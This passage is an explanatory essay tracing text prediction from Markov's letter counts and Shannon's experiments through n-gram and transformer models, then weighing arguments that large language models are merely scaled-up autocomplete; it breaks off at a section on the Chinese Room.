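# Are large language models intelligent, or a continuation of autocomplete?

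## How text prediction developed from letter counts to chatbots

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Given the unfinished sentence "The dog ate the", a phone keyboard ranks the words that might follow and shows the top few, perhaps "food", "cake" and "whole". A chatbot asked to finish the same sentence also ranks possible next words. It adds one of them to the text, ranks the candidates for the word after that, and continues until the answer is complete.

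People draw opposite conclusions from this similarity. Some hold that a chatbot is a much larger version of the keyboard's text predictor, and that its fluent writing is no sign of intelligence. Others reply that predicting text well enough requires intelligence, that later training has changed what these systems are, or that their performance is enough to show they are intelligent. The dispute is easier to follow if you know what the keyboard and the chatbot have in common, and what researchers changed in developing one from the other.

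### Predicting a word by counting

A language model assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. Each is a conditional probability, the chance of a particular next word given the words before it, which researchers call the context. For example, P(bone | the dog ate the) is the probability of "bone" after "the dog ate the".

The simplest way to get such numbers is to count. Suppose that the corpus, the body of text available for counting, consists of four sentences:

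- the dog ate the bone
- the dog chased the cat
- the cat ate the fish
- the dog slept

The word "the" occurs seven times. "Dog" comes after it three times, "cat" twice, and "bone" and "fish" once each. So P(dog | the) is 3/7, P(cat | the) is 2/7, and the other two words get 1/7 each. This is a bigram model, which works from pairs of words. More generally, an n-gram model takes the last few words and predicts the next one from how often each word followed them in its training data.

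A bigram model uses only the last word, so its top prediction after "the dog ate the" is "dog". A trigram model does better because it uses the last two words. "Ate the" occurs twice in the corpus, once before "bone" and once before "fish", so the model gives each a probability of 1/2. Longer contexts carry more information, but they are rarer, and most never occur in the corpus. Much of the work on language models up to about 2010 tried to manage this trade-off.

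Current systems predict tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. A token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023), a guide for readers outside the field, describes the usual way to build a vocabulary of tokens. A program starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in the data, adds that pair as a new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. Since the single characters stay in the vocabulary, the model can handle any string, including newly invented words. But the program splits words in languages with little text in the data into many small pieces, which affects how well the model handles those languages.

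### Measuring a prediction

Researchers judge a language model by the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. They could instead count how often its first guess is wrong, but as Serrano and colleagues point out, early models missed the exact next word so often that this score hardly separated good models from bad ones.

The measure of surprise at a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Suppose a model gave the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The surprises are 1, 2 and 3 bits, and their average is 2 bits. This average is the prediction loss:

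loss = −(1/N) × the sum of log₂ P(token | context) over all N tokens

Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss, here 2² = 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens at every step. The loss is simply the logarithm of the perplexity, so the two always rank models in the same order, and lower is better for both. (Developers often use natural logarithms, which changes the unit and nothing else.)

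A model that has memorised its test text can reach a perplexity close to 1, the lowest possible value. Researchers therefore keep the test text out of the training data and treat an unusually low score as a sign that some of it leaked in.

### Markov's poem and Shannon's book

The idea that text forms a chain of probabilities is older than the computer. On January 23, 1913, the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov presented an analysis of Alexander Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin* to the Imperial Academy of Sciences in St. Petersburg. According to *First Links in the Markov Chain* (Hayes, 2013), Markov took the first 20,000 letters, dropped the spaces and punctuation, sorted the letters into vowels and consonants, and counted pairs with pencil and paper. Vowels made up 8,638 of the letters, or 43%. If each letter were independent of the one before it, the text should have contained about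 3,731 pairs of consecutive vowels, but Markov found 1,104. By these counts, the chance that a letter was a vowel was about 13% after another vowel and about 66% after a consonant.

Markov made these counts as part of a dispute with another mathematician, Pavel Nekrasov, and not because he wanted to predict poetry. Nekrasov had argued that the law of large numbers (the tendency of averages to settle down as cases accumulate) holds only for independent events. Since crime statistics obey the law, he reasoned, individual acts must be independent and therefore free. Markov proved that the law also covers many chains of dependent events, and he used *Onegin* as a real example. His study gave language modelling the method of using counts to estimate the probability of the next symbol given the present one.

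Claude Shannon of Bell Labs used the same kind of statistics to produce text. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), he built increasingly close approximations to English. To make each letter depend on the one before, he opened a book at random and picked a letter, turned to another page, read until that letter appeared, and wrote down the letter after it. He then looked for that new letter on another page, and so on. This let him use the book instead of a table of probabilities. Letter pairs produced strings like "ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE", and letter triples produced "IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT". The same procedure with whole words, which amounts to a bigram model, produced a passage containing "attack on an English writer that the character of this".

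Shannon noticed that the samples stayed coherent over about twice the span of text used to generate them. For example, a process that used pairs of words gave plausible runs of four words or more. Going further by hand would have taken enormous labour, and Shannon stopped there. Chatbots still run the same loop of picking a next item according to its probability, adding it, and repeating.

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon had a person guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, revealing the right letter after each guess. In one passage of 129 characters, counting spaces, 89 guesses (69%) were right. Mistakes were most common at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible. In a second version, the subject kept guessing each character until they got it right. Of 102 characters, 79 took one guess and only eight took more than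 five.

These games also showed that prediction can be used to compress text. Shannon replaced every correctly guessed letter with a dash. An identical twin of the guesser, who would make the same guesses, could restore the whole passage from the dashes and the remaining letters. A better guesser would therefore leave fewer letters to send.

To estimate the entropy of English numerically, Shannon drew 100 samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and varied how many letters the subject could see. With 100 preceding letters, the subject's first guess was right 80 times out of 100. Shannon used the distribution of guesses to calculate upper and lower bounds on the entropy, which is the average surprise left for the best possible predictor. The table compares these bounds with the values he calculated from frequency tables, and its last column converts bits into perplexity.

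| Basis of the prediction | Bits per character | Perplexity per character |
|---|---|---|
| None: 26 letters and the space, all equally likely | 4.76 | 27 |
| Frequencies of single characters | 4.03 | 16 |
| The preceding character | 3.32 | 10 |
| The two preceding characters | 3.1 | 8.6 |
| A person who sees 100 preceding characters | 0.6 to 1.3 | 1.5 to 2.5 |

The bounds are rough because they rest on a small sample from one book, and Shannon acknowledged considerable sampling error. Even so, the gap between the last two rows is too large for sampling error to explain. Shannon attributed the human advantage to an implicit knowledge of words, idioms, clichés and grammar, which lets a speaker finish a half-heard phrase. Tables of short letter sequences capture little of this knowledge.

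### Speech recognition and the problem of unseen words

Text prediction became an engineering tool at IBM. The company started a speech recognition group in 1972, partly because it worried that customers would one day have all the computing power they needed, and recognising speech would use up a great deal of it. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, tells the story as the group's former leader. The group treated speech as a message that had passed through a noisy channel. Given a sound signal A, the recogniser searched for the word string W with the highest value of

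P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor, the acoustic model, is the probability that someone who speaks those words produces that sound. The second, which IBM's researchers named the language model, is the probability that someone would say those words at all. "They left their coats" and "they left there coats" sound the same, so only the language model can distinguish them. The researchers also coined the term "perplexity" for a measure of how hard a recognition task was.

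At first the group worked with sentences from a small artificial grammar, which had a perplexity of about 7. Around 1978 it moved on to real IBM correspondence with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, which required a model of actual English. Stan Petrick, a linguist in the group, had promised to "just make a little grammar" but never did. The group settled for trigrams at the suggestion of a colleague, John Cocke.

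A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion trigrams. Any collection of office letters could contain only a tiny fraction of them, so many ordinary phrases had a count of zero. A zero count means a zero probability, and the recogniser would then get the phrase wrong however clearly the speaker pronounced it. Smoothing fixes this by taking a little probability from the sequences in the data and giving it to the missing ones. IBM's first method used a weighted average of three estimates, based on the last two words, the last word and no context.

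The four-sentence corpus shows how this works. "Chased the" occurs once, before "cat", so a plain trigram model gives "the cat chased the dog" a probability of zero. But "dog" follows "the" in 3 cases out of 7 and makes up 3 of the corpus's 18 words. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the smoothed probability of "dog" after "chased the" is

0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 3/7 + 0.1 × 3/18 ≈ 0.145

Jelinek's team never liked the trigram model. They thought it was crude and were "sure" that something based on grammar would beat it. Adding the parts of speech of the preceding words did not help. Using decision trees to group contexts did help, but the gain was too small to justify the added complexity, especially after the internet supplied enormous amounts of text to count.

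In a short abstract, Jelinek described the task common to all these attempts. A word's full history is too varied to count, so a modeller has to decide which histories to treat as equivalent and then estimate the probabilities reliably from data. A trigram model treats two histories as equivalent if they end in the same two words. It therefore makes identical predictions after "the dog ate the" and "the committee ate the", but shares no statistics between "the dog ate the" and "the dog devoured the".

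### The first "large language models"

For about three decades, the most dependable way to improve an n-gram model was to count more text. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues at Google (2007) took this further than anyone before them, training models on up to 2 trillion tokens and producing as many as 300 billion n-grams. The models were for translation systems, which at the time used one component to propose possible translations and a language model to favour those that read like natural sentences.

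At that size, the standard smoothing methods required a lot of computation, so the team introduced one that required little and named it Stupid Backoff. If the corpus contains the full sequence, the program uses its relative frequency. If not, the program drops the earliest word, looks up the shorter sequence, and multiplies the result by a fixed penalty of 0.4. In the toy corpus, "dog" after "chased the" would score 0.4 × 3/7, or about 0.17. The scores no longer add up to 1, so they are not strictly probabilities. With enough data, the method still came close to the quality of Kneser-Ney smoothing, the best of the established techniques.

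The phrase "large language model" has since changed its meaning. It now refers to a neural network with billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) trained on a very large body of text. Google's 2007 system was a giant table of counts. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, a fraction of what Google's system had processed thirteen years earlier. The quantity of text alone therefore cannot explain why GPT-3 could write an essay when the earlier system could not.

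Google's speech recognition shows both the progress made by counting word sequences and the limits of that method. *Voice Search Language Modeling* (Chelba, 2011) describes models built from 230 billion words of search queries. A trigram model cut down to 15 million n-grams had a perplexity of 190. Keeping 7.7 billion n-grams, about 500 times as many, lowered it to 132, and using sequences of up to five words lowered it to 108. Even this largest model lacked nearly a quarter of the five-word sequences in the test data.

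Most people first encountered text prediction on their phones. SwiftKey, a keyboard app from 2010, offered three likely next words above the keys, and similar features soon came with every smartphone. Serrano and colleagues suggest starting a message and repeatedly accepting one of the offered words. The first few words make sense together, but the text then drifts into grammatical nonsense, much as Shannon's did.

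### Neural networks replace the tables

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had published a way around Jelinek's problem in 2003. Their model gave each word a vector, a list of numbers, and a neural network calculated the probabilities of the next word from the vectors of the last few words. Training adjusted the vectors and the network together. Words that appear in similar surroundings, such as "ate" and "devoured", came to have similar vectors, so what the model learned from sentences with one also applied to sentences with the other. Nobody had to decide in advance which histories were equivalent. But the method needed far more computation than counting, and hardware took years to become fast enough.

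By 2018 neural prediction was in everyday use. That year Google introduced Smart Compose in Gmail, which showed a suggested ending for the user's sentence in grey. It was still plainly autocomplete, but it completed whole phrases and took the subject line and the previous email into account.

That same year, researchers changed their view of what language models were good for. According to Serrano and colleagues, the field had long valued these models only for judging fluency, meaning whether a text is grammatical and coherent. Then Peters and colleagues (2018) trained a language model first and used it as the starting point for other tasks, such as answering questions about a paragraph or working out what a pronoun refers to. The resulting systems far outperformed equivalents without a language model. Serrano and colleagues explain this using the sentence opening "The Declaration of Independence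 was signed by the Second Continental Congress in the year". Grammar alone is enough to predict that a number comes next, but a model that puts a high probability on "1776" must have absorbed some history from its data.

All of today's well-known chatbots use the transformer, a network design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in 2017 for machine translation. Earlier networks mostly processed text one word at a time. A transformer processes all parts of a long text at once during training, which suits graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. Developers could therefore train larger models on more text in the same time. It is hard to tell whether the transformer also has advantages beyond faster training. Serrano and colleagues note that nobody has trained the older designs at a comparable size, because it would take far too long.

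### How a transformer predicts the next token

A transformer of the kind used in chatbots turns a context into probabilities in these steps. The figures are those of GPT-3.

1. The program splits the context into tokens and looks up a vector of 12,288 numbers for each one. It adds information about the token's position, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same tokens.
2. An operation called attention lets each token's vector take in information from the tokens before it. The network computes a weight for every earlier token and for the current one. The weights add up to 1, and the network mixes in information from each token in proportion to its weight. In "The dog ate the bone because it was hungry", the vector for "it" can draw heavily on "dog". The parameters determine what gets a high weight, and training sets the parameters.
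3. A smaller network then transforms each vector separately.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together make up one layer. The vectors pass through 96 layers, each with its own parameters, and by the end the vector at the last position reflects the whole context.
5. From that last vector the program calculates a score for each of about 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. If there were only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%.

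The program then picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats the steps. It never looks up how often a sequence occurred in the training text. GPT-3 could use up to 2,048 tokens of context, whereas Google's largest voice search model used four words.

### From pretraining to ChatGPT

A new transformer has random parameters and produces gibberish. In pretraining, the first training stage, it learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. At each position in a passage, the training program computes the loss from the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have reduced the loss, and adjusts each one slightly in that direction. Pretraining consists entirely of repeating this process over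 billions or trillions of tokens. No one has to label the data, because the correct next token is already in the text.

A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, was a base model whose largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI gave it a two-sentence opening about scientists who discover a herd of unicorns in the Andes, and it wrote several more paragraphs in the style of a news report, with a named biologist, quotations and a theory of the animals' origin. OpenAI had picked the best of ten attempts, and the story described the unicorns as having four horns. But it stayed on its subject throughout, which no n-gram model could do. GPT-3, a year later, was over a hundred times larger and could often perform a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt.

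Base models are awkward to use as assistants. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", one may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", since lists of quiz questions are common on the web. Developers deal with this through post-training, which covers all training after pretraining. In one part, the model is given instructions paired with good responses and learns to predict the responses. Another part, reinforcement learning, makes outputs that score well more probable. The scores may come from people, who choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. The training program converts many such choices into a signal for adjusting the parameters. For mathematics or programming, the scores can come from automatic checks of the answer.

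OpenAI released ChatGPT, a post-trained model with a chat window, in late November 2022. Within a few months it had more than 100 million users, and the press called it the fastest-growing application in history. People had been able to hold typed conversations with programs since ELIZA in the 1960s, but no earlier program had reached such a large audience.

Like Shannon with the book, ChatGPT writes by choosing a likely next item, adding it and repeating the process. The book, the table of counts and the transformer are very different ways of finding a likely item. This leaves open whether the shared procedure makes a chatbot the same kind of thing as a phone keyboard, or whether the answer depends on what a system has to do to get the probabilities right.

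## The case that large language models are bigger autocomplete

People who regard a chatbot as a scaled-up phone keyboard often put the view in a short phrase, such as "spicy autocomplete". Written out in full, it is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. LLMs are the same kind of thing as autocomplete.
2. Autocomplete is not intelligent.
3. More data and more computing power do not change what kind of thing a system is.
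4. Therefore, LLMs are not intelligent.

Most of the dispute concerns Premise 1, the continuity claim. But the argument also needs a much stronger claim than Premise 2 appears to make. Nobody thinks that a phone keyboard is intelligent, but the conclusion follows only if nothing of the keyboard's kind is intelligent, whatever its size. A pocket calculator and a weather service's supercomputer both do arithmetic, yet no one infers from the calculator's inability to forecast a storm that the supercomputer can't forecast one either. Anyone who argues from the keyboard to the chatbot has to say how the two are alike, and then show that this similarity is what keeps the keyboard from being intelligent.

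### Popular statements of the claim

"Fundamentally, large language models are autocomplete systems," Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West write in *Autocomplete in Overdrive*, the first lesson of their online course about LLMs. They describe LLMs as far more powerful than the autocomplete on a phone but similar in principle. As an example, they ask readers to finish a sentence about a horse and a cow that eat their fill of grass and return home to the ____. Most people answer "barn", and so does ChatGPT. Bergstrom and West find it amazing that a single algorithm can hold a conversation, revise prose and write code this way, but they warn that these successes should not persuade anyone that LLMs understand human experience or can reason logically. They concede that a system that merely predicted text could not simulate conversation so well, and they attribute that skill to a second stage of training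 on what people want to hear.

Tyler Austin Harper made the argument with fewer qualifications in *The Atlantic* in June 2025, writing that LLMs produce text without thinking, by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". Kelsey Piper (2026) quotes this sentence in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* and rejects it, mainly because of what later training adds. In September 2026, Klapdor proposed calling LLMs "text processors" in *AI is just a Text Processor*, arguing that a tool that turns one text into another is far from intelligence.

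### Four senses of "same kind"

None of these writers specifies what makes two systems the same kind of thing. There are at least four possibilities:

- **Same task:** both systems take a text and assign probabilities to what comes next.
- **Same mathematical family:** both belong to one class of models, with properties that mathematicians can prove for the whole class.
- **Same yardstick:** researchers score both by prediction loss.
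- **Same sort of ability:** both succeed by picking up patterns in their training text, and the LLM has simply picked up more of them.

Large language models and autocomplete both predict the next word, belong to the same family of models and are scored by the same measure. Anyone can check this without giving the model a problem to solve. It is harder to tell whether their abilities are alike, which is the question that matters for intelligence. The shared features therefore count against intelligence only if they are evidence of similar abilities. The phrase "stochastic parrots" adds a separate claim about meaning.

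### An LLM as a Markov model

The strongest technical case for a shared mathematical family comes from the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2023), in the online notebook *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*. Shalizi, who was still updating the notebook in April 2026, warns that it records someone working out what to think and carries no authority. The argument itself is short. An LLM has a maximum context length, say K tokens, and nothing before the last K tokens can affect its prediction:

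P(next token | all the text so far) = P(next token | the last K tokens)

This equation defines a Markov model of order K. Markov's study of *Eugene Onegin* used order 1, a trigram model has order 2, and GPT-3 has order 2,048.

In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) proved that a language model is equivalent to a Markov chain. They treat all the text in the model's window as one state. The model moves to the next state by adding a token at the end and, if the window is full, dropping the oldest one. With only two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible states. From 011 the model can move only to 110 or 111, with the probabilities it gives to 0 and 1 as the next token. Zekri and colleagues trained a small GPT-like network on a sequence of 40 zeros and ones, in which each digit depended on whether the three before it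 had an even sum. The network was small enough that they could then prompt it with every state and record its complete behaviour in a 14-by-14 table, which is interchangeable with the network.

Zekri and colleagues showed that if a model of this type generates text for long enough, it reaches a fixed distribution of texts that no longer depends on the prompt. The toy network needed about 300 steps to get there at the normal level of randomness and about 30 at a higher one. Their bound on the time this takes grows with the size of the context window.

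Shalizi points out another consequence, which is that no finite-order Markov model can represent certain patterns exactly. If a coin is tossed repeatedly, with heads written as 0 and tails as 11, every unbroken block of 1s has an even length. Predicting the next digit requires only one bit of memory, to record whether you are halfway through a pair. But a model whose window contains only 1s cannot determine whether the length of the block so far is odd or even. With a window of 1,000 digits this hardly ever matters, since about 500 tosses in a row would have to come up tails. Shalizi admits to having no idea what the limitation means in practice. A chatbot can also get around it by writing "odd so far" into its own context and using the note later, which the coin example does not allow.

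The proof by Zekri and colleagues does not depend on how a model gets from the context to the probabilities, so it covers a transformer, a table of counts, or anything else that applies a fixed rule to a limited window. It would even cover a person who reads the last 1,000 tokens of a text, writes the next one, and then loses all memory of having done so. If this person begins every turn in the same state of mind, the resulting text comes from a Markov model of order 1,000. A Markov model can therefore process the text in its window in almost any way, though it cannot use anything earlier.

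### Attention as a statistical method of 1964

Shalizi makes a similar point about attention, the operation that lets each token's vector take in information from earlier ones. In 1964 two statisticians, E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson, independently proposed a way to estimate an unknown value from known cases. It averages the known values and gives more weight to the cases most similar to the new one. If x₀ is the new case, the xᵢ are known cases with values yᵢ, and K is a function that measures similarity, then

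estimate = sum of K(xᵢ, x₀) × yᵢ, divided by the sum of K(xᵢ, x₀)

Suppose you want to estimate the rent of a flat from three others that rent for 900, 1,000 and 2,000 euros, and their similarity scores are 5, 4 and 1. The estimate is the average rent weighted by similarity, (5 × 900 + 4 × 1,000 + 1 × 2,000) / 10 = 1,050 euros. Statisticians call this kernel smoothing, and the kernel is K, the function that gives the similarity scores.

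Attention uses the same formula. The new case is the vector at the current position, and the known cases are the vectors at the current and earlier positions. To measure similarity, the network multiplies the vectors by matrices of learned parameters, combines the results into a single number, and raises the constant e to that power. The values are the information the network mixes in. Shalizi credits Tsai and colleagues with publishing the equivalence first, in 2019.

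Shalizi objects partly to the name "attention". Human attention selects some things and ignores others, whereas the smoother gives some weight to every vector. The computer scientist Drew McDermott called the habit of naming parts of a program after the mental abilities programmers hope to produce "wishful mnemonics", and Shalizi thinks "attention" is a clear example. This is a good reason not to treat the word as evidence of anything mental, but a much weaker reason to judge the whole system, since a misleading name for one component doesn't affect what the components can do together.

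Unlike a transformer, a smoother of 1964 keeps its data and compares each new case with them, using a similarity function that a statistician has chosen. A transformer does not keep its training text. It compares the tokens of the current text with one another, and training determines what counts as similar. It also runs many smoothers in parallel, passes their results through a further network, and repeats this in each layer. Shalizi does not use the equivalence to belittle LLMs, and points out that researchers worked on kernel methods for years without achieving anything like what LLMs do.

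### Why a table of counts could not do the same

If an LLM is a Markov model, one might picture it as an enormous version of the tables in speech recognisers. A simple count shows that this picture is wrong. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000 positions, which is small by current standards. Any token can stand at any position, so the number of possible contexts is

50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁶⁹⁹

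*Analysis of Statistical Language Model* (2026), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a 100,000-token vocabulary, which allows 10⁵⁰ different sequences of ten tokens. For GPT-3, Zekri and colleagues put the number of possible moves between states at about 10⁹⁶³², compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. GPT-3's training data came to less than 10¹² tokens, and a text of that length contains at most 10¹² different contexts, so it could cover only a tiny fraction of the possible contexts, even those just ten tokens long.

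Nearly all of these sequences are gibberish that no user would type, but the plausible ones are still far too numerous. Shannon's lower estimate for the entropy of English was 0.6 bits per character, and 1,000 tokens of English come to about 4,000 characters. That gives 2,400 bits, or roughly 2²⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁷²² plausible texts. If the true figure were only 0.1 bits per character, there would still be about 10¹²⁰.

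Almost every long context that a chatbot receives is new to it, so it cannot get its probabilities by looking up what came next the last time. It has to generalise from the contexts in its training data to new ones that resemble them in some useful way. It also cannot store all of its training text for comparison. Shalizi notes that LLMs memorise particular passages word for word, but that their parameters take up far less memory than the full training text would.

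This refutes the claim that an LLM is a giant lookup table, but not the continuity claim, because older models also generalised. Smoothing at IBM and Stupid Backoff at Google both gave scores to word sequences that were missing from the data. Shalizi describes what a transformer does as "some sort of complicated implicit smoothing across contexts". A defender of the continuity claim can therefore accept the count and reply that LLMs are just better at smoothing. The methods differ greatly, though. Backoff usually shrinks a prompt of 1,000 tokens to its last few words, while a transformer can use a name or an instruction from the first line.

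Zekri and colleagues compared LLMs with simple counting as ways to predict the next state of a Markov chain. They gave several LLMs sequences generated from Markov chains and checked the models' probabilities for the next state against the true ones. With a chain of three states, the small Google model Gemma 2B did about as well as counting. With 700 states, which represented the positions of a randomly moving particle, Gemma was clearly more accurate. This is probably because counting treats positions 350 and 351 as unrelated labels, although a particle at one is likely to be near the other a moment later.

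Finite-order Markov models of language are very old, and students can write one in a first programming course. Many people have tried variable context lengths and other refinements, but Shalizi concedes knowing of none who came anywhere close to current LLMs. The notebook puts the reaction "It's Just a Markov Model" beside amazement that a mere Markov model can do such things. Shalizi thinks that understanding LLMs requires being clear about what is new in them and explaining why this way of building a Markov model works so much better than the others.

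The comparison is incomplete because nobody has given the older methods the same resources. Shalizi has proposed an experiment with Lempel-Ziv, the algorithm behind the compression program gzip, which builds a dictionary of sequences that recur in a text. Any such compressor can also be used as a predictor. If adding "bone" to a text makes the compressed version three bits longer, the implied probability of "bone" is 2⁻³, or 1/8. Shalizi would like someone to give Lempel-Ziv as much memory as an LLM has for its parameters, feed it the same training text, and install it in a chatbot. With enough data its perplexity should be comparable to the LLM's, because mathematicians have proved that Lempel-Ziv eventually compresses a very wide class of sources as well as possible. Nobody knows whether even the whole web is enough data. If the two systems had similar perplexity but only one could hold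 a conversation, that would show that equal perplexity does not mean equal abilities. The closest existing experiment Shalizi has found is a 2023 study by Delétang and colleagues, which used ordinary gzip without the extra memory.

### Does scale leave the kind unchanged?

Premise 3 fits only part of the history. Between the early keyboards and GPT-3, developers added data and computing power, but they also replaced tables of counts with neural networks.

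A defender can start from a better example, Gmail's Smart Compose, which was a neural network and plainly autocomplete. The step from there to a large base model is mostly a matter of size. Whether the premise holds then depends on what "kind" means. If a system's design determines its kind, scale cannot change the kind, by definition. But then premise 2 has to cover every system with that design at every size, and the failings of a small one are poor evidence for it. If abilities determine the kind, scale may well change it, and only tests at different sizes can show whether it does.

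### Vannacci's argument from a known mechanism

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that the behaviour of LLMs already shows human-level intelligence. In a reply, *AI and the human mind*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects that they compare people and LLMs by their outputs, as if both were black boxes. Vannacci considers only the human mind a black box, because nobody fully understands how it produces behaviour. Human intelligence is also the source of the concept of intelligence. LLMs are artefacts that work by "statistical optimization of token prediction", even if their complexity makes individual outputs hard to trace. In Vannacci's view, this mechanism is enough to explain what they do, so there is no need to infer intelligence as well. Vannacci argues that to establish artificial general intelligence, someone would have to show that the known mechanism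 alone cannot fully account for a system's behaviour.

*A.I. Isn't People*, from the newsletter Today in Tabs, rejects the idea that nobody really understands LLMs. It notes that the programmer Andrej Karpathy has written a working one in 200 lines of Python, and argues that big companies' models differ from it only in scale and efficiency.

Both arguments confuse the procedure that produces a model with the model itself. Karpathy's 200-line program describes how to train and run a network, but it does not contain the billions of parameters of a large model, which no one wrote or checked one by one. A person could know every line of the program and still not know why the model got a particular question right.

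Vannacci's phrase is too general for the same reason. A trigram model is also a product of the statistical optimisation of token prediction, since the relative frequencies it uses are the probabilities that minimise the loss on the training text. Because the phrase describes both models, it cannot explain why GPT-3 could often perform a new task after a few examples in the prompt and a trigram model cannot. An explanation would have to describe what training built inside the larger model, which might or might not include something that deserves to be called reasoning.

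Vannacci's test for artificial general intelligence also has a problem. Vannacci accepts that such a system is possible in principle. But mechanisms account for the behaviour of every machine, so complete plans of even an intelligent one would count against its intelligence. A complete neuroscience would count against human intelligence in the same way, unless people are exempt because intelligence is defined by reference to them. That exemption may be reasonable, but it is no reason to think that a known mechanism rules out intelligence in anything else.

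### The redescription fallacy

Arguments that large language models are just bigger autocomplete often commit what the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call the redescription fallacy. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), they define it as inferring that a system cannot have some cognitive capacity because its operations can be described in simpler, less flattering terms. A piano can be described as a set of hammers that strike strings, yet it produces harmony. The brain can be described as a collection of firing neurons. Such an argument becomes valid, they write, only with evidence that a system of the type described inherently cannot have the capacity in question.

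Their later survey, *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), applies the idea to next-token prediction. People commit the fallacy when they argue that LLMs learn by reducing prediction error, therefore only predict tokens, and therefore cannot reason. Millière and Buckner object that this argument leaves out post-training, which optimises the model for other things, and treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does.

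Harper's sentence about statistically informed guesses fits this description closely, but Vannacci's argument fits it only in part. Vannacci concludes that we need not suppose LLMs are intelligent, not that they cannot be. This argument appeals to the simplest adequate explanation, and the piano example does not answer it. The better reply is that the proposed explanation is inadequate, because it applies equally well to systems that do far less.

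Defenders of the continuity claim still have several answers, one of which is that the burden of proof lies with those who say LLMs are more than autocomplete. Psychologists who study animals have long preferred a simple explanation of clever behaviour until experiments rule it out, and Millière and Buckner themselves recommend treating LLMs this way. Their null hypothesis is Blockhead, an imaginary machine from a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, which converses perfectly by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone could say. They conclude that LLMs are more than Blockheads, since they produce text absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. They needed this evidence about trained models because finding a fallacy in the argument for continuity would not have been enough to reject the null hypothesis.

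Defenders of this view can also offer evidence, which merely redescribing LLMs as autocomplete does not provide. Millière and Buckner describe a sophisticated sceptic who grants that LLMs generalise but holds that they do so mainly by interpolation. On this account, LLMs succeed on problems close to many training examples and become unreliable where examples are few. In support, the sceptic can point to cases in which a trivial change in the wording of a task makes performance collapse. This version of the argument makes a testable claim about where LLMs succeed and fail, and it does not mention token prediction.

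One reader replied to Piper that LLMs are next-token predictors at every stage, and that post-training only shifts the probabilities. This is correct as a description of the output, but shifting the probabilities can have small or enormous effects, so the description doesn't establish how much post-training changes what a model can do.

Finally, a defender can compare an LLM to a library catalogue instead of a phone keyboard. Prompting it is something like searching a library for passages close to the prompt and sampling from what comes next, although the model generates new text. Shalizi's *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) follows the psychologist Alison Gopnik in making this comparison, and calls LLMs "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". The catalogue explains more than the keyboard does, because a retrieval system can be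 enormously useful and can draw on the intelligence of everyone whose writing it contains. This view needs the same support from tests as the interpolation view, because retrieval explains less as a model solves more problems unlike any in the library.

### Which of the four senses hold

LLMs and keyboards do perform the same task, which is predicting what text comes next. The essay *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists, Tireless Bullshitters, and Persuasive Imposters*, a review of two books about AI, traces the origin of today's systems to Shannon's guessing experiment of 1950, in which a person made the predictions. People perform this task by thinking, but Shannon's frequency tables performed it without thinking, so performing it does not establish whether a system thinks.

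Autocomplete and large language models can also be scored on the same measure, prediction loss, just as Shannon's human subject and his tables could both be scored on how well they predicted text. Prediction loss measures how well a system predicts, but not how it makes its predictions.

A large language model with fixed parameters and a fixed window also belongs to the same mathematical family as autocomplete when it generates text on its own. This limits its memory, and it eventually loses the prompt. These results rarely apply directly to chatbots in use, because new information enters the window from users' messages and, for many chatbots, from web searches and files.

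The continuity claim would show that LLMs lack intelligence only if it held for their abilities. The other three similarities don't establish that, because a human who predicts text can share them all. Failures on slightly reworded problems support the claim about ability, but the gap between LLMs and every earlier Markov model is evidence against it. To settle the matter, researchers have to test models on problems that their training text does not cover and find out what happens inside the models when they answer correctly.

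## The case that models handle words without understanding them

You can reject the comparison with a phone keyboard and still doubt that an LLM understands anything it writes. Some philosophers and linguists argue that a system trained on text learns how words are arranged but not what they mean. A group of cognitive scientists accepts that LLMs have mastered language, but points out that language and thought are separate abilities in people. Others compare an LLM to a library, which passes on what people know without knowing anything itself. Sceptics often cite these views together, although the views contradict one another on whether an LLM's words mean anything.

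### The Chinese Room and the octopus

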